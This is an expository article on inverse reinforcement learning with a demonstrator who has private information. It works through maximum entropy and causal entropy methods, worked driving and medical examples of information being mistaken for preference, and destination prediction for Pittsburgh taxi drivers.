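# Inferring rewards from a demonstrator who knows more than the learner

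## What reward inference assumes the learner can see

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out a demonstrator's goals from its behaviour. The demonstrator may be a person, an animal or a machine, and the learner is the algorithm or analyst that studies its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a score for each thing that may happen, and a machine searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early method in 2000. Engineers have since used IRL to teach helicopters difficult manoeuvres and to predict drivers' routes, and medical researchers use it to study which objectives guide doctors' choices of treatment.

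*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) repeats Russell's argument for inferring a demonstrator's reward instead of copying her behaviour, which is that a reward carries over to changed circumstances better than a set of habits does. If we know how much a driver dislikes delay, we can predict what she will do when a road closes, which we couldn't do if we had only memorised her turns. The argument assumes that the learner has found the right reward, but demonstrators often act on things the learner has no record of. For example, a driver knows where she is going, and a doctor has seen the patient. Private information is anything that the demonstrator acts on and the learner does not observe.

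### A commuter's choices as a decision process

The usual model of a demonstrator is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the demonstrator got there.

Take a woman who drives to work every morning. Her state is the junction she has reached and her action is the turn she takes there. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory, or path, is one morning's whole sequence of junctions and turns. Features are numbers that describe what a path contains; for her, let them be minutes on the road and tolls paid. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up:

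reward(path) = θ·f(path) = θ_minutes × minutes + θ_toll × tolls

The learner tries to infer the reward weights θ. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes and has one toll, the back road takes 30 minutes and has none, and the demonstrator took the motorway on seven of ten recorded mornings. The recorded feature averages, written f̂, are then 23 minutes and 0.7 tolls.

Many weights would explain this record. For example, setting them all to zero makes every path equally good, so whatever she does counts as optimal. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng proposed looking for behaviour whose feature averages match the demonstrator's. Since the reward is linear, behaviour that matches f̂ earns the same average reward as hers under her true weights, whatever they are. But many mixtures of paths can match the same averages, and matching does not determine which to use.

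### Maximum entropy and the shape of the fit

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used a principle from statistical physics to choose among the probability distributions over paths whose feature averages match f̂. It chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(path) log P(path), which favours one path over another only as far as those averages require.

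To find it, attach a multiplier to each matching condition and set the derivative with respect to each P(path) to zero. The result is −log P(path) − 1 + θ·f(path) + λ = 0, where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranged:

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(path)) over all paths

The weights θ were introduced as multipliers on the matching conditions, without any assumption that they were a reward. We interpret them as a reward because paths with a higher θ·f are exponentially more probable. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) consider this interpretation "(somewhat) justified" because the equations closely resemble those of ordinary planning.

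What remains is to find the θ under which the record is most probable. The average log-probability of the recorded paths is θ·f̂ − log Z(θ), so the learner minimizes

log Z(θ) − θ·f̂

The slope of this function is the model's feature averages minus the recorded averages. If the model's average for minutes on the road is higher than the recorded one, fitting lowers the weight on minutes, and it stops when the averages match.

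The function is also convex, or bowl-shaped, because its second derivative is the variance of the features under the model (with several features, their covariance), and a variance is never negative. Any local minimum of a convex function is also its lowest value, so a search that goes downhill will approach the one best value from any starting point. Two analysts with the same record and the same features will therefore get the same predictions, and if those predictions are bad, the search is not the cause. This guarantee generally fails when the model has hidden variables, which are quantities whose values are missing from the data.

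More than one θ can achieve the best value, however. The commuter's record fixes only the ratio of motorway mornings to back-road mornings, which requires −10·θ_minutes + θ_toll = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A weight of −0.1 per minute and −0.15 per toll satisfies this, and so does −0.2 per minute and −1.15 per toll. A downhill search that starts from zero would reach a slightly positive weight for tolls, which would imply that she likes paying them. If she had also sometimes taken a third route, of 25 minutes and no toll, her choices would separate the two weights. Convexity does not settle the question of identification, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. A best θ may also not exist. If she had taken the motorway on all ten mornings, the fit would keep improving as the weights grew without limit, which is one reason practitioners add a penalty on large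 weights.

Maximum entropy IRL finds a distribution over paths and returns a single θ. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, mistakenly describes it as finding a distribution over reward functions. Bayesian IRL, a separate family of methods, does return such a distribution.

### Choices made before the outcome is known

So far, each action has had a predictable outcome. When outcomes are partly random, the 2008 method is only an approximation. It multiplies the weight of each path by the probability of the chance events along it, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

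That assumption can fail badly. Suppose the commuter chooses between a toll-free main road that takes 20 minutes and a lane over a railway crossing that takes 10 minutes if the crossing is clear and 50 if a freight train is blocking it. The crossing is blocked on half of all mornings, and she finds out only when she gets there. Each minute of travel lowers her reward by 0.1. The lane takes 30 minutes on average, so she should mostly avoid it. But the path formula gives the lane a total weight of 0.5·e⁻¹ + 0.5·e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.19, against e⁻² ≈ 0.14 for the main road, and so predicts that she takes the lane on 58 per cent of mornings. No weight on minutes, positive or negative, brings that prediction below about 47 per cent, so the formula cannot describe a driver who sensibly keeps off the lane.

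Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, explain that the formula goes wrong by treating the demonstrator as if she could choose the outcome along with the action, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability. It gives a clear crossing a penalty of 1.0 for travel time and 0.69 for its probability, which total less than the 2.0 for the main road, even though real drivers can't choose whether the crossing is clear.

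Their remedy is to change which entropy the learner maximizes. They call whatever the model takes as given rather than predicts "side information"; here it is the sequence of states. Ordinary conditional entropy measures the uncertainty of each action given the whole sequence, including states that come later. Causal entropy measures the uncertainty of each action given only what had been revealed when the demonstrator took it:

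H(A‖S) = the sum over t of H(action at t | states up to t, actions before t)

Maximizing causal entropy subject to the same feature matching gives a policy that the learner can compute backwards from the last step:

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + the expected value of V(next state)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of an action and V the value of a state. Because chance now enters through an expected value, the lane is worth −3 and the main road −2, and the model predicts the lane on 27 per cent of mornings. The last line is softmax choice: the demonstrator takes each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. (Economists reach the same formula by supposing that the chooser sees a private random shock to each option.)

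Because V uses a log-sum instead of a plain maximum, the value of a turn depends on all of its continuations, not only the best one. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper, three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. With a maximum, softmax choice gives the lone path a probability of one half and each of the others a quarter. With the log-sum, the shared turn has a higher value because it has two continuations, and each path has a probability of one third.

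When each action has only one possible outcome, causal entropy IRL reduces to the 2008 method, and log Z(θ) is V at the starting state. The fit is convex in both cases for the same reason. For a fixed policy, its entropy plus θ·(its feature averages − f̂) is a straight-line function of θ. The learner's objective at each θ is the maximum of these functions over all policies, and a maximum of straight-line functions is always convex. In optimization theory, this objective is called the dual of the original problem of choosing a policy.

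Ziebart and colleagues describe the original problem as convex, while Gleave and Toyer write that in general it isn't, but they are using different variables. The matching conditions are linear in the probabilities of whole action sequences, given the states revealed along the way, but not in the separate action probabilities at each step, because the conditions multiply those together. The learner solves the dual in either case. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) adds that with ordinary entropy in place of causal entropy, finding the maximizing policy is a non-convex problem even in an MDP.

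The 2010 paper's evidence for causal entropy as a predictor comes from simulation. In one test, three agents chased and avoided each other on a four-by-four grid under six settings, and the causal model predicted their moves consistently better than the older kind of model. The test suited the causal model because the simulated agents couldn't foresee chance events, but most real demonstrators can't either. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to games with very large populations, and again lets each action depend only on past states.

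### Whose information is it?

Causal entropy accounts for when information arrived but leaves open who received it. The definition conditions each action on "the states up to t", a phrase that refers both to what the demonstrator knew when acting and to what the learner has recorded.

The conclusion that the demonstrator and learner see the same things rests on two assumptions that authors usually state separately. The first is that the demonstrator sees the true state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the standard MDP as giving the agent direct access to it. The second is that the learner sees everything in the demonstrator's trajectories, which Arora and Doshi include in their formal definition of IRL by assuming that all trajectories are "perfectly observed". The conclusion also requires the recorded states to include everything the demonstrator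 acted on.

The assumption holds even when the demonstrator has incomplete information. In another experiment, Ziebart and colleagues simulated a mechanic trying to fix a car that won't start. He can't see which part has failed, but he can test a component to learn whether it works, or repair it. Each action has a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a time requirement. The learner has to predict the mechanic's next action. Even with a tenth of the training data, its model predicted better than one that only counted past behaviour. But the learner conditions on all the mechanic's test results. Neither of them knows the state of the untested parts, so the learner averages over the possibilities just as the mechanic does. If the mechanic had also heard a click from the starter motor that nobody recorded, the model could not have accounted for it.

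*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical version. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset omits it. The learner therefore sees patients who look alike receive A in 25 per cent of cases and B in 75 per cent. Assuming softmax choice, it infers that B is worth log 3 ≈ 1.1 more than A and that the doctors choose somewhat erratically. Their choices have 0.81 bits of entropy given the record but none given the blood pressure, so the apparent noise comes entirely from the missing measurement.

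Nothing in the record contradicts this. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between the two explanations depends on whether one already has more trust in the data collection or in the doctors. They place more trust in the doctors, and ask how much information would have to be missing for the recorded actions to look near-optimal. Their method first fits one shared reward to the record, then holds it fixed and looks for the smallest adjustment to the reward, case by case, that accounts for the remaining behaviour. The adjustment measures how much information may be missing, but does not recover the blood pressure. If the doctors really were erratic, the method would count their errors as missing information.

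### Four things that can be hidden

Blood pressure is an example of a gap in the recorded data. It is part of the state of the world and the demonstrator saw it, but it is missing from the file. A gap may be a variable that nobody logged, or it may be an action or a stretch of path that was out of the learner's view. The second kind is called occlusion. In Arora and Doshi's example, a car trying to merge onto a motorway is watching a driver who knows where she is, but other cars block its sensor.

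The demonstrator's goal may also be hidden from the learner, even when the learner's record of the world is complete. Our commuter's destination was fixed, but most drivers go to different places on different days, and a turn that looks wasteful on the way to the office is sensible on the way to the dentist.

The learner may know the true state of the world without knowing what the demonstrator observed. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the demonstrator receives imperfect observations and acts on a belief, a probability for each possible state. Methods that use this model often need a lot of extra information. The one by Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim that Arora and Doshi describe gives the learner either the demonstrator's full policy or the sequence of its observations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and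 Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats a harder version, in which the demonstrator also chooses how closely to look and incurs a penalty for looking more closely. The learner must estimate this penalty as well as the reward, and the method finds a set of possible answers rather than a single one. Such a demonstrator may know less about the world than the learner does, but its belief is still hidden from the learner.

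Last, the learner may not see a lasting trait or context, such as a driver's temperament, a doctor's skill, or the circumstances in which someone is making a judgement. It stays the same throughout an episode or a career, so every action the person takes gives some evidence about it. By contrast, a goal may last for only one trip, and a patient's blood pressure may stay the same for only an hour.

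These four cut across another distinction, between a demonstrator who knows more about the world and one who knows more only about its own aims. A doctor who has read the patient's blood pressure knows something that any colleague with the same aims would act on in the same way. A doctor who is treating for comfort rather than cure also knows something that isn't in the file, but what she knows is her own aim, which gives a colleague with other aims no reason to act.

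A fact the learner can't see and a preference it doesn't know about can produce identical records. Suppose again that A makes up 25 per cent of treatments. If this is because a quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, the same doctors will prescribe A half the time at a hospital where half the patients have it. If it is because a quarter of the doctors put comfort first and A is the more comfortable treatment, they will prescribe A 25 per cent of the time at any hospital. In the first case the learner is missing only a fact about the patient, while in the second it is missing part of the doctors' reward.

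## A driver who has heard the traffic report: information mistaken for preference

When a demonstrator acts on a fact that the learner lacks, the learner can infer preferences that the demonstrator doesn't have. The following invented example is small enough to work through by hand.

Every morning a driver chooses between a highway and a back road. The highway takes 10 minutes when it is clear and 20 minutes when it is jammed, which happens on 40 per cent of mornings. The back road always takes 13. She listens to the traffic report before leaving, so she knows which kind of morning it is. She cares only about time, with a weight of w = 1 per minute of delay, and she chooses by softmax. With two options, softmax depends only on the difference between them:

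P(back road) = σ(w × (highway minutes − back-road minutes)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

On clear mornings the difference is −3 minutes, and she takes the back road with probability 0.047. On jammed mornings the difference is +7 minutes, and the probability is 0.999. Her overall probability of taking it is 0.6 × 0.047 + 0.4 × 0.999 = 0.428.

Now suppose the learner has a long record of her choices and the average travel time of each road, but doesn't know which mornings had jams. The highway takes 14 minutes on average, so the back road looks faster by a minute. If she disliked delay with w = 1 and knew only the averages, she would take the back road on 73 per cent of mornings, but she takes it on about 43 per cent. The only weight that fits is w = log(0.428/0.572) = −0.29, so the learner concludes that she likes delay.

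An analyst who finds this absurd might hold w at 1 and give the back road its own reward, b. The fit then requires 1 + b = −0.29, so b = −1.29, and the driver seems to dislike back roads as much as 1.29 extra minutes of driving. This is more plausible, since the road might be bumpy or badly lit, but it is also false. Every pair with w + b = −0.29 fits the record perfectly, including w = 0, which describes a driver who doesn't care about time at all. All of these answers are misattributions, meaning that they attribute to reward a choice that was due to private information.

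### What the wrong rewards do on new roads

The two false rewards would do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a route planner must choose between a road that takes 10 minutes and one that takes 30. With w = −0.29, it picks the 30-minute road. With w = 1 and a penalty of 1.29 for back roads, it picks the 10-minute road, whichever one is the back road. Under this second reward, it picks the slower road only when the back road is faster by less than 1.29 minutes, so it never wastes more than that on a trip.

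Both inferred preferences predict the driver's own choices poorly. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam from 40 to 80 per cent and she keeps listening to the report, she will take the back road on 81 per cent of mornings. The liking for delay predicts that she will take it on 19 per cent, and the distaste for back roads predicts 98 per cent.

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans warned of this kind of failure in IRL when the model is mis-specified, so that its candidate explanations do not include the truth. They argue that a learner designed only to predict the actions in its data can easily infer the wrong values. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that infers he enjoys boring tasks will be right 99 per cent of the time, but it will wrongly predict that he keeps doing them when a shortcut to the goal appears.

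Real drivers may already have produced a paradox like the invented one. On two freeways in Minnesota, people driving alone can pay to use the carpool lanes. The toll changes every three minutes, rising as the lanes fill up in order to deter drivers. In *HOT or Not*, Janson and Levinson compared two years of toll changes with traffic in the three minutes after each change, and found that use of the lanes went up after the toll did. Where the result was statistically significant, a 1 per cent increase in the toll was associated with a 0.34 to 0.84 per cent increase in use. A learner that saw only the tolls and the drivers' choices would infer that these drivers like paying. Janson and Levinson suggest that drivers take a high toll as a sign of congestion ahead, and so expect paying it to save them more time.

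That is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it. Traffic builds up during rush hour, so use could rise after a toll increase even if nobody had looked at the toll. The researchers also changed the toll schedule in three field experiments, but only one gave consistent results. In that experiment, tolls were 39 per cent higher than a year before, and traffic density in the lanes was 8 per cent higher. The researchers had estimated that the new schedule would raise the average toll by about 15 per cent. Fuller lanes probably caused some of the remaining toll increase.

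### Adding the jam as a hidden variable

Going back to the invented driver, suppose the learner now knows that 40 per cent of mornings have jams and that she always hears about them. It still has no record of which mornings those were, so it treats the jam as a hidden variable and averages over the two possibilities:

P(back road) = 0.6 × σ(−3w) + 0.4 × σ(7w)

At w = 1 this gives 0.428. The likelihood, the probability of the record for a given w, is therefore highest at the true weight, and the learner no longer has to assume that the driver likes delay or dislikes back roads. But the likelihood has a second, lower peak near w = −0.22, where the model predicts back roads on 46.6 per cent of mornings.

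This peak occurs near w = −0.22 because the back road's predicted share reaches a low of 46.6 per cent there, and a small change in w in either direction moves it further from the recorded 42.8. At w = 0 she ignores time and takes each road half the time. If she instead likes delay slightly, she takes the highway more often on jammed mornings, when it is 7 minutes slower, and the back road more often on clear mornings, when it is 3 minutes slower. While w is close to zero, the effect of each shift on the overall shares is proportional to the number of minutes times the share of mornings, which is 2.8 for jammed mornings and 1.8 for clear ones. The shift to the highway therefore has the larger effect, and the back road's share falls below half. As her liking for delay grows, the shift on jammed mornings levels off first, because she is already taking the highway on nearly all of them. She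 continues to take the back road more often on clear mornings, so its overall share rises again, towards 60 per cent.

The lowest point between the two peaks is at w = +0.22, where the model's share is 53.4 per cent. A hill-climbing method, which always moves in the direction that improves the fit, will end at the wrong peak if it starts below that value, for example at zero, a common starting point. Expectation-maximization (EM), the usual algorithm for models with hidden variables, also climbs from wherever it starts.

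This could not happen if the learner had a log of the jams, because the fit would then be convex, as in maximum entropy IRL. Without the log, the probability of each choice is an average of two softmax probabilities, one that falls as w increases and one that rises, and averaging them can make the fit non-convex.

The usual remedy is to start the search from several places and keep the best result. That works here only with a lot of data, because the true peak is barely higher than the false one. A hundred mornings would favour w = 1 over w = −0.22 by a factor of about 1.3 on average, and a thousand by about 19. A short record may also mislead by chance. If she took the back road on 47 of the first 100 mornings, both a positive and a negative weight would fit the record perfectly.

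### Was she informed at all?

The hidden-variable model assumes that she heard the report. A learner that isn't sure of this has a worse problem than a second peak, because an informed driver with w = 1 and an uninformed driver with w = −0.29 both take the back road on exactly 42.8 per cent of mornings. Recording more mornings in the same way would not distinguish them. A driver who hears the report on 94 per cent of mornings and dislikes delay twice as much also fits just as well.

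Economists have debated for decades how to separate preferences from expectations. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) argues that many combinations of the two can explain the same choices, so neither can be inferred from choices alone. One of its examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything after a rejection. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six hypothetical proposers, who combine one of two preferences (selfish or fair) with one of three beliefs about which offers will succeed. Four of the six offer half, and two of those four are selfish. With $10 at stake, a selfish proposer may believe that the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 for an offer of nothing to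 1 for an offer of everything. If he offers c dollars, he expects to gain (10 − c) × c/10, which is largest when c is 5.

Economists usually deal with this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities of whatever they are uncertain about. Manski thinks it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that this is generally even roughly true. He points out that labour economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, so it is hard to see how teenagers could know. More importantly for our driver, he also notes that rational expectations are correct only given the information a person has. A driver who has heard the report and puts the chance of a jam at 0 or 100 per cent has rational expectations, and so does one who missed it and puts the chance at 40 per cent. The assumption therefore doesn't help the learner tell which of these drivers it is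 watching.

The learner can also go wrong by assuming that people know more than they do. Manski shows that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what schooling will earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider their ability may conclude that they don't care about earnings. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes he knew it was closed will infer that he wanted a walk. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) reports an experiment in which users had mistaken beliefs about how their actions would affect the world. Maximum causal entropy IRL learned the wrong rewards when it assumed those beliefs were correct, but learned accurate ones when its model included the mistakes.

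Steinhardt and Evans separate mis-specification from the problem of identification, and the driver example shows why. A learner that assumes the driver hasn't heard the traffic report is mis-specified, and more data will only make it more confident in a false answer. If the learner instead allows that she may have heard it, the true explanation is among its candidates, but it has no way to tell which one is true. A later section covers the formal results on when it can.

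### Data that would settle it

The learner can tell the explanations apart only by observing situations in which they predict different behavior. The table gives the share of mornings on which each kind of driver would take the back road.

| Mornings observed | Hears the report, w = 1 | Knows only averages, w = −0.29 | Knows only averages, w = 1, distaste for back roads of 1.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
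| All ordinary mornings | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Ordinary mornings, highway clear | 5% | 43% | 43% |
| Ordinary mornings, highway jammed | 99.9% | 43% | 43% |
| Both roads known to take 13 minutes | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| Highway known to be clear | 5% | 70% | 1% |

A log of the jams is by far the most useful. Ten mornings with the log would typically favour the true explanation over either of the others by nearly 300 to 1. Mornings when everyone knows the two roads take equal time would reveal a distaste for back roads, but not a liking for delay, since neither road is slower. To detect a liking for delay, the learner needs mornings when the roads are known to take different times, such as Sundays if the highway never jams then.

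Dickstein and Morales (2018), in *What Do Exporters Know?*, ran a test of this kind on Chilean firms. They inferred the fixed cost of exporting from firms' decisions about which countries to sell to. Assuming that firms foresaw their profits perfectly, the researchers estimated that exporting to the United States cost a chemical firm $1.6 million. Their cost estimates were 40 to 60 per cent lower when they assumed that firms forecast their profits from just three facts: the distance to the country, Chile's total exports there in the previous year, and their own sales at home. Under the weaker assumption that firms knew at least those three facts, the costs were only 10 to 15 per cent of the perfect-foresight estimates. Tests of what the firms knew rejected perfect foresight. Large firms' choices were consistent with knowing the previous year's conditions in each foreign market, but small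 firms' choices were not.

The learner could also watch the same person in different circumstances. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify a reward, up to a constant. But the learner also has to be right about what the person knows. Suppose it watches our driver when jams occur on 40 per cent of mornings and again when they occur on 80 per cent, while still believing that she knows only the averages. It can fit both records perfectly with w = 0.43 and a distaste for back roads of 0.72, but both numbers are wrong. A third environment would reveal the mistake. If the highway never jammed, these weights would predict the back road on 12 per cent of mornings, but she would take it on only 5 per cent.

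The learner could also ask her each morning how likely a jam is. Manski recommends asking people for probabilities, and says he found very little scientific basis for economists' long-standing distrust of such questions. In surveys, people answer them as readily as they answer questions in words, and they use the whole scale from 0 to 100, usually rounding to the nearest 5. A driver who listens to the report would give an answer near 0 or near 100, while one who doesn't would say about 40 every time. The learner has to ask before she sets off, because by the evening she may have found out about the jam by driving into it.

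## Taxi drivers whose destination is unknown

A taxi driver knows her destination when she sets off, but a learner watching her finds it out only when the trip ends. The learner can therefore study finished trips and then guess where a driver is going on a trip that is still under way. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues did this with taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008). Their method, PROCAB (Probabilistically Reasoning from Observed Context-Aware Behavior), applies maximum entropy IRL to a whole city's roads.

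### Fitting the weights to finished trips

The researchers recruited 25 drivers, with between one month and 40 years of experience, and logged their positions by GPS for three months. They matched the resulting 100,000-plus miles of driving to a map of more than 300,000 road segments. They assumed that a trip had ended wherever a taxi stayed nearly still for long enough. The destinations are estimates, because a taxi dropping off a passenger may stop for no longer than one waiting at a red light. Mistaking a red light for a destination probably distorts the weights little, because any part of an efficient route is also an efficient route between its endpoints. Missing a real stop is worse, because a trip to the station followed by a trip to the airport then looks like one very inefficient trip to the airport. The researchers discarded trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular.

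The features of a route were its miles on each type of road, in each speed category and with each number of lanes, and its number of turns of each kind. The researchers added features for accidents, congestion and closures, using traffic reports collected every 15 minutes, similar to the log of jams that the learner in the previous section needed. They also gave each road segment its own feature to capture anything the map left out. The weight on that feature can reflect that drivers generally avoid a street, but not that one driver heard that morning that it was blocked. The researchers penalized large weights to keep the model from overfitting the training trips.

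PROCAB works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. To fit the weights, it needs the sum Z of e^(−cost) over all paths from a trip's start to its destination. There are far too many paths to list, but the learner can get the sum from passes over the map. The backward pass sets Z to 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else, and then repeatedly updates every other junction:

Z(junction to goal) = the sum, over roads leaving the junction, of e^(−cost of road) × Z(end of road to goal)

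Each round extends the paths by one road, and the researchers capped the number of rounds. The forward pass does the same thing outwards from the start, giving Z(start to junction). Together they give the number of times the model expects a driver on this trip to use any particular road:

Z(start to beginning of road) × e^(−cost of road) × Z(end of road to goal) / Z(start to goal)

Multiplying this by the road's features and summing over all roads gives the model's feature averages. Fitting the model makes these match the recorded averages.

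The learner's problem stays convex when destinations differ from trip to trip, as long as the learner knows them. Each trip adds a convex function to the function the learner minimizes, and a sum of convex functions is convex. The learner must also assume that the same weights apply to every destination. In a later review, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues expect this to hold when people's purposes are similar. The assumption would fail if passengers paid tolls to catch a flight but not to get to a restaurant, and the learner would then find a toll weight between the two.

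The researchers fitted one set of weights for all 25 drivers on 80 per cent of the trips and tested it on the rest. When they gave the model the destination, it predicted 93.2 per cent of turns correctly, or 91.0 per cent without the traffic reports and the time of day. The best model that only counted past turns predicted 86.2 per cent correctly. PROCAB's predicted routes shared 82.6 per cent of their distance with the real ones, against 72.5 per cent for the fastest routes estimated from distances and speed categories. Drivers seem to care about more than travel time, although some of the gap may come from errors in the estimated times.

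### Guessing the goal from half a route

Now suppose a driver started at A and has reached B, and the learner doesn't know her goal, g. If it did, the probability that her trip would begin this way would be the total weight of all paths to g that start with this stretch, divided by the total weight of all paths from A to g:

P(path from A to B | g) = e^(−cost of path from A to B) × Z(B to g) / Z(A to g)

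The first factor is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the learner applies Bayes' rule:

P(g | path from A to B) ∝ P(g) × Z(B to g) / Z(A to g)

P(g) is the prior probability of each goal, before the trip begins. The ratio measures how much better placed the driver is to reach g now than when she set off.

Suppose she is going either to her office or to the dentist, and each has one route so much better than the others that Z is roughly e^(−cost of that route). She has driven from A to B, at a cost of 4 units. The office is 12 units from A and 8 from B, so B is on the way. The dentist is 5 units from A and 4 from B, so going through B adds 3 units. The ratio of Z at B to Z at A is e⁻⁸/e⁻¹² = e⁴ for the office and e⁻⁴/e⁻⁵ = e for the dentist. If the two goals were equally likely at the start, the odds that she is going to the office are now e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1.

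She is nevertheless closer to the dentist, so a learner that left out Z(A to g) would compare e⁻⁸ with e⁻⁴ and favour the dentist by 55 to 1. A second, equally good route to the office that avoided B would double Z(A to office) and reduce the odds in favour of the office to 10 to 1, because only half the drivers going there would pass through B. The odds also depend on the size of the weights. With a penalty of 1 unit per minute, a three-minute detour gives odds of 20 to 1, but with a penalty of 0.1 it gives only 1.35 to 1.

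Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, prove that leaving out this term can make a learner misidentify a demonstrator. An existing method infers a reward from the states a demonstrator visits, without allowing for how hard different goals are to reach. They construct a case in which this method confuses two demonstrators, even though it has learned the best policy for every possible reward. Their own method avoids calculating Z. A program picks goals for a simulated robot, which practises reaching them, and a neural network learns to predict the goal from the robot's path. Because the goal of each attempt is known, every attempt is a labelled example, and the network's predictions come to reflect how hard each goal is to reach.

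In simulations, this method imitated demonstrations better than the older one, but the missing term probably explains only part of the difference. When both methods simply took the last state of the demonstration as the goal, the older one still did far worse.

### How close the guesses came

Ziebart and colleagues tested destination prediction on 1,881 trips not used in training. They compared PROCAB with a Markov model, which counts the turns past drivers took on the way to each area, and with their own version of Predestination, a system by Krumm and Horvitz that assumes drivers take efficient routes across a grid. The table gives the average distance in kilometres between the predicted and true destinations. For the other two methods, it shows whichever version did best at each point, which slightly favours them.

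| Share of trip seen | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 6.94 | 6.40 |
| Predestination | 7.74 | 7.26 | 5.17 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| PROCAB, most probable destination | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| PROCAB, average of possible destinations | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

PROCAB's advantage is largest early in the trip, but only if it predicts the average location of all the possible destinations, weighted by their probabilities. This average is a safe guess when predictions are scored by distance, because it is rarely very far from any of the possible destinations. But it may be a place where nobody is going, such as the middle of a river. A navigation device needs the actual destination to warn a driver about a closed road, and PROCAB's single best guess after a tenth of the trip was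 worse than the Markov model's.

PROCAB and Predestination used the same prior, which depended on where the trip began, so the prior doesn't explain the difference between them. The original Predestination had a more detailed prior and might have done better with it. The prior matters most when the route fits several goals equally well. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues' companion paper, a driver heads west, which makes three destinations in the east very unlikely. The model then divides the probability between the two destinations in the west mainly according to the prior. Taxi drivers go to many more places than most people do, so the researchers expect ordinary drivers' destinations to be much easier to predict.

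### When the training trips have no destinations

A learner may also have to fit the weights without knowing the goals. The recordings may stop before the drivers arrive, for example, or the demonstrator may pass through her goal without stopping. The learner must then add up the probability of each recorded stretch over all the goals that the driver may have had:

log P(path from A to B) = log of the sum over g of P(g) × e^(−cost of path) × Z(B to g) / Z(A to g)

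The fit is no longer guaranteed to be convex. Even with only one possible goal, the expression contains log Z(B to g) minus log Z(A to g). Both terms are convex, but the difference between two convex functions need not be. With several goals, the learner also averages over explanations that may shift the weights in opposite directions, as it did with the jammed and clear mornings. The next section shows how expectation-maximization fits such a model.

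Ignoring the goals would keep the fit convex, but the weights would then have to account for where people are going. Suppose an avenue leads east to the airport, a lane leads west to the station, and 80 per cent of passengers are going to the airport. Drivers then choose the avenue four times as often as the lane, and a learner that ignores goals infers that they prefer it by log 4 ≈ 1.39 units. If a passenger then wants to go to a hotel that both roads reach equally quickly, the learner predicts the avenue with 80 per cent probability, while drivers with no preference would take it half the time. PROCAB would make this worse because it has a separate weight for each road segment, giving it over 300,000 weights that could encode such false preferences.

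A learner that knows the goals avoids this mistake because it compares only routes to the same place. In this example, it correctly concludes nothing about whether drivers like the avenue, because drivers going to the airport had no other route.

Pedestrian forecasting has a similar problem, since a camera often loses sight of people before they arrive. *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (2020) describes a model that learns one reward for the ground people walk on and another for the places where they finish. The walker collects the second reward only once, on arrival, so a popular doorway can have a high value without making the pavement outside it seem attractive. But learning two rewards doesn't always reveal whether people prefer the route or the destination. In the taxi example, a reward of 1.39 for reaching the airport would fit the data as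 well as a reward of 1.39 for using the avenue. To tell them apart, the learner would need trips that used the avenue to go somewhere else.

### Robot arms and longer lists of goals

The same inference applies wherever someone is moving towards one of several targets, such as icons on a screen. Jain and Argall use it in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* to help people operate a robot arm with a joystick. As the user moves the arm, the robot updates the probability that each object within reach is the target. One of the methods they compare with their own uses the ratio from the office example, but replaces each sum with the single best path and uses distance as the cost.

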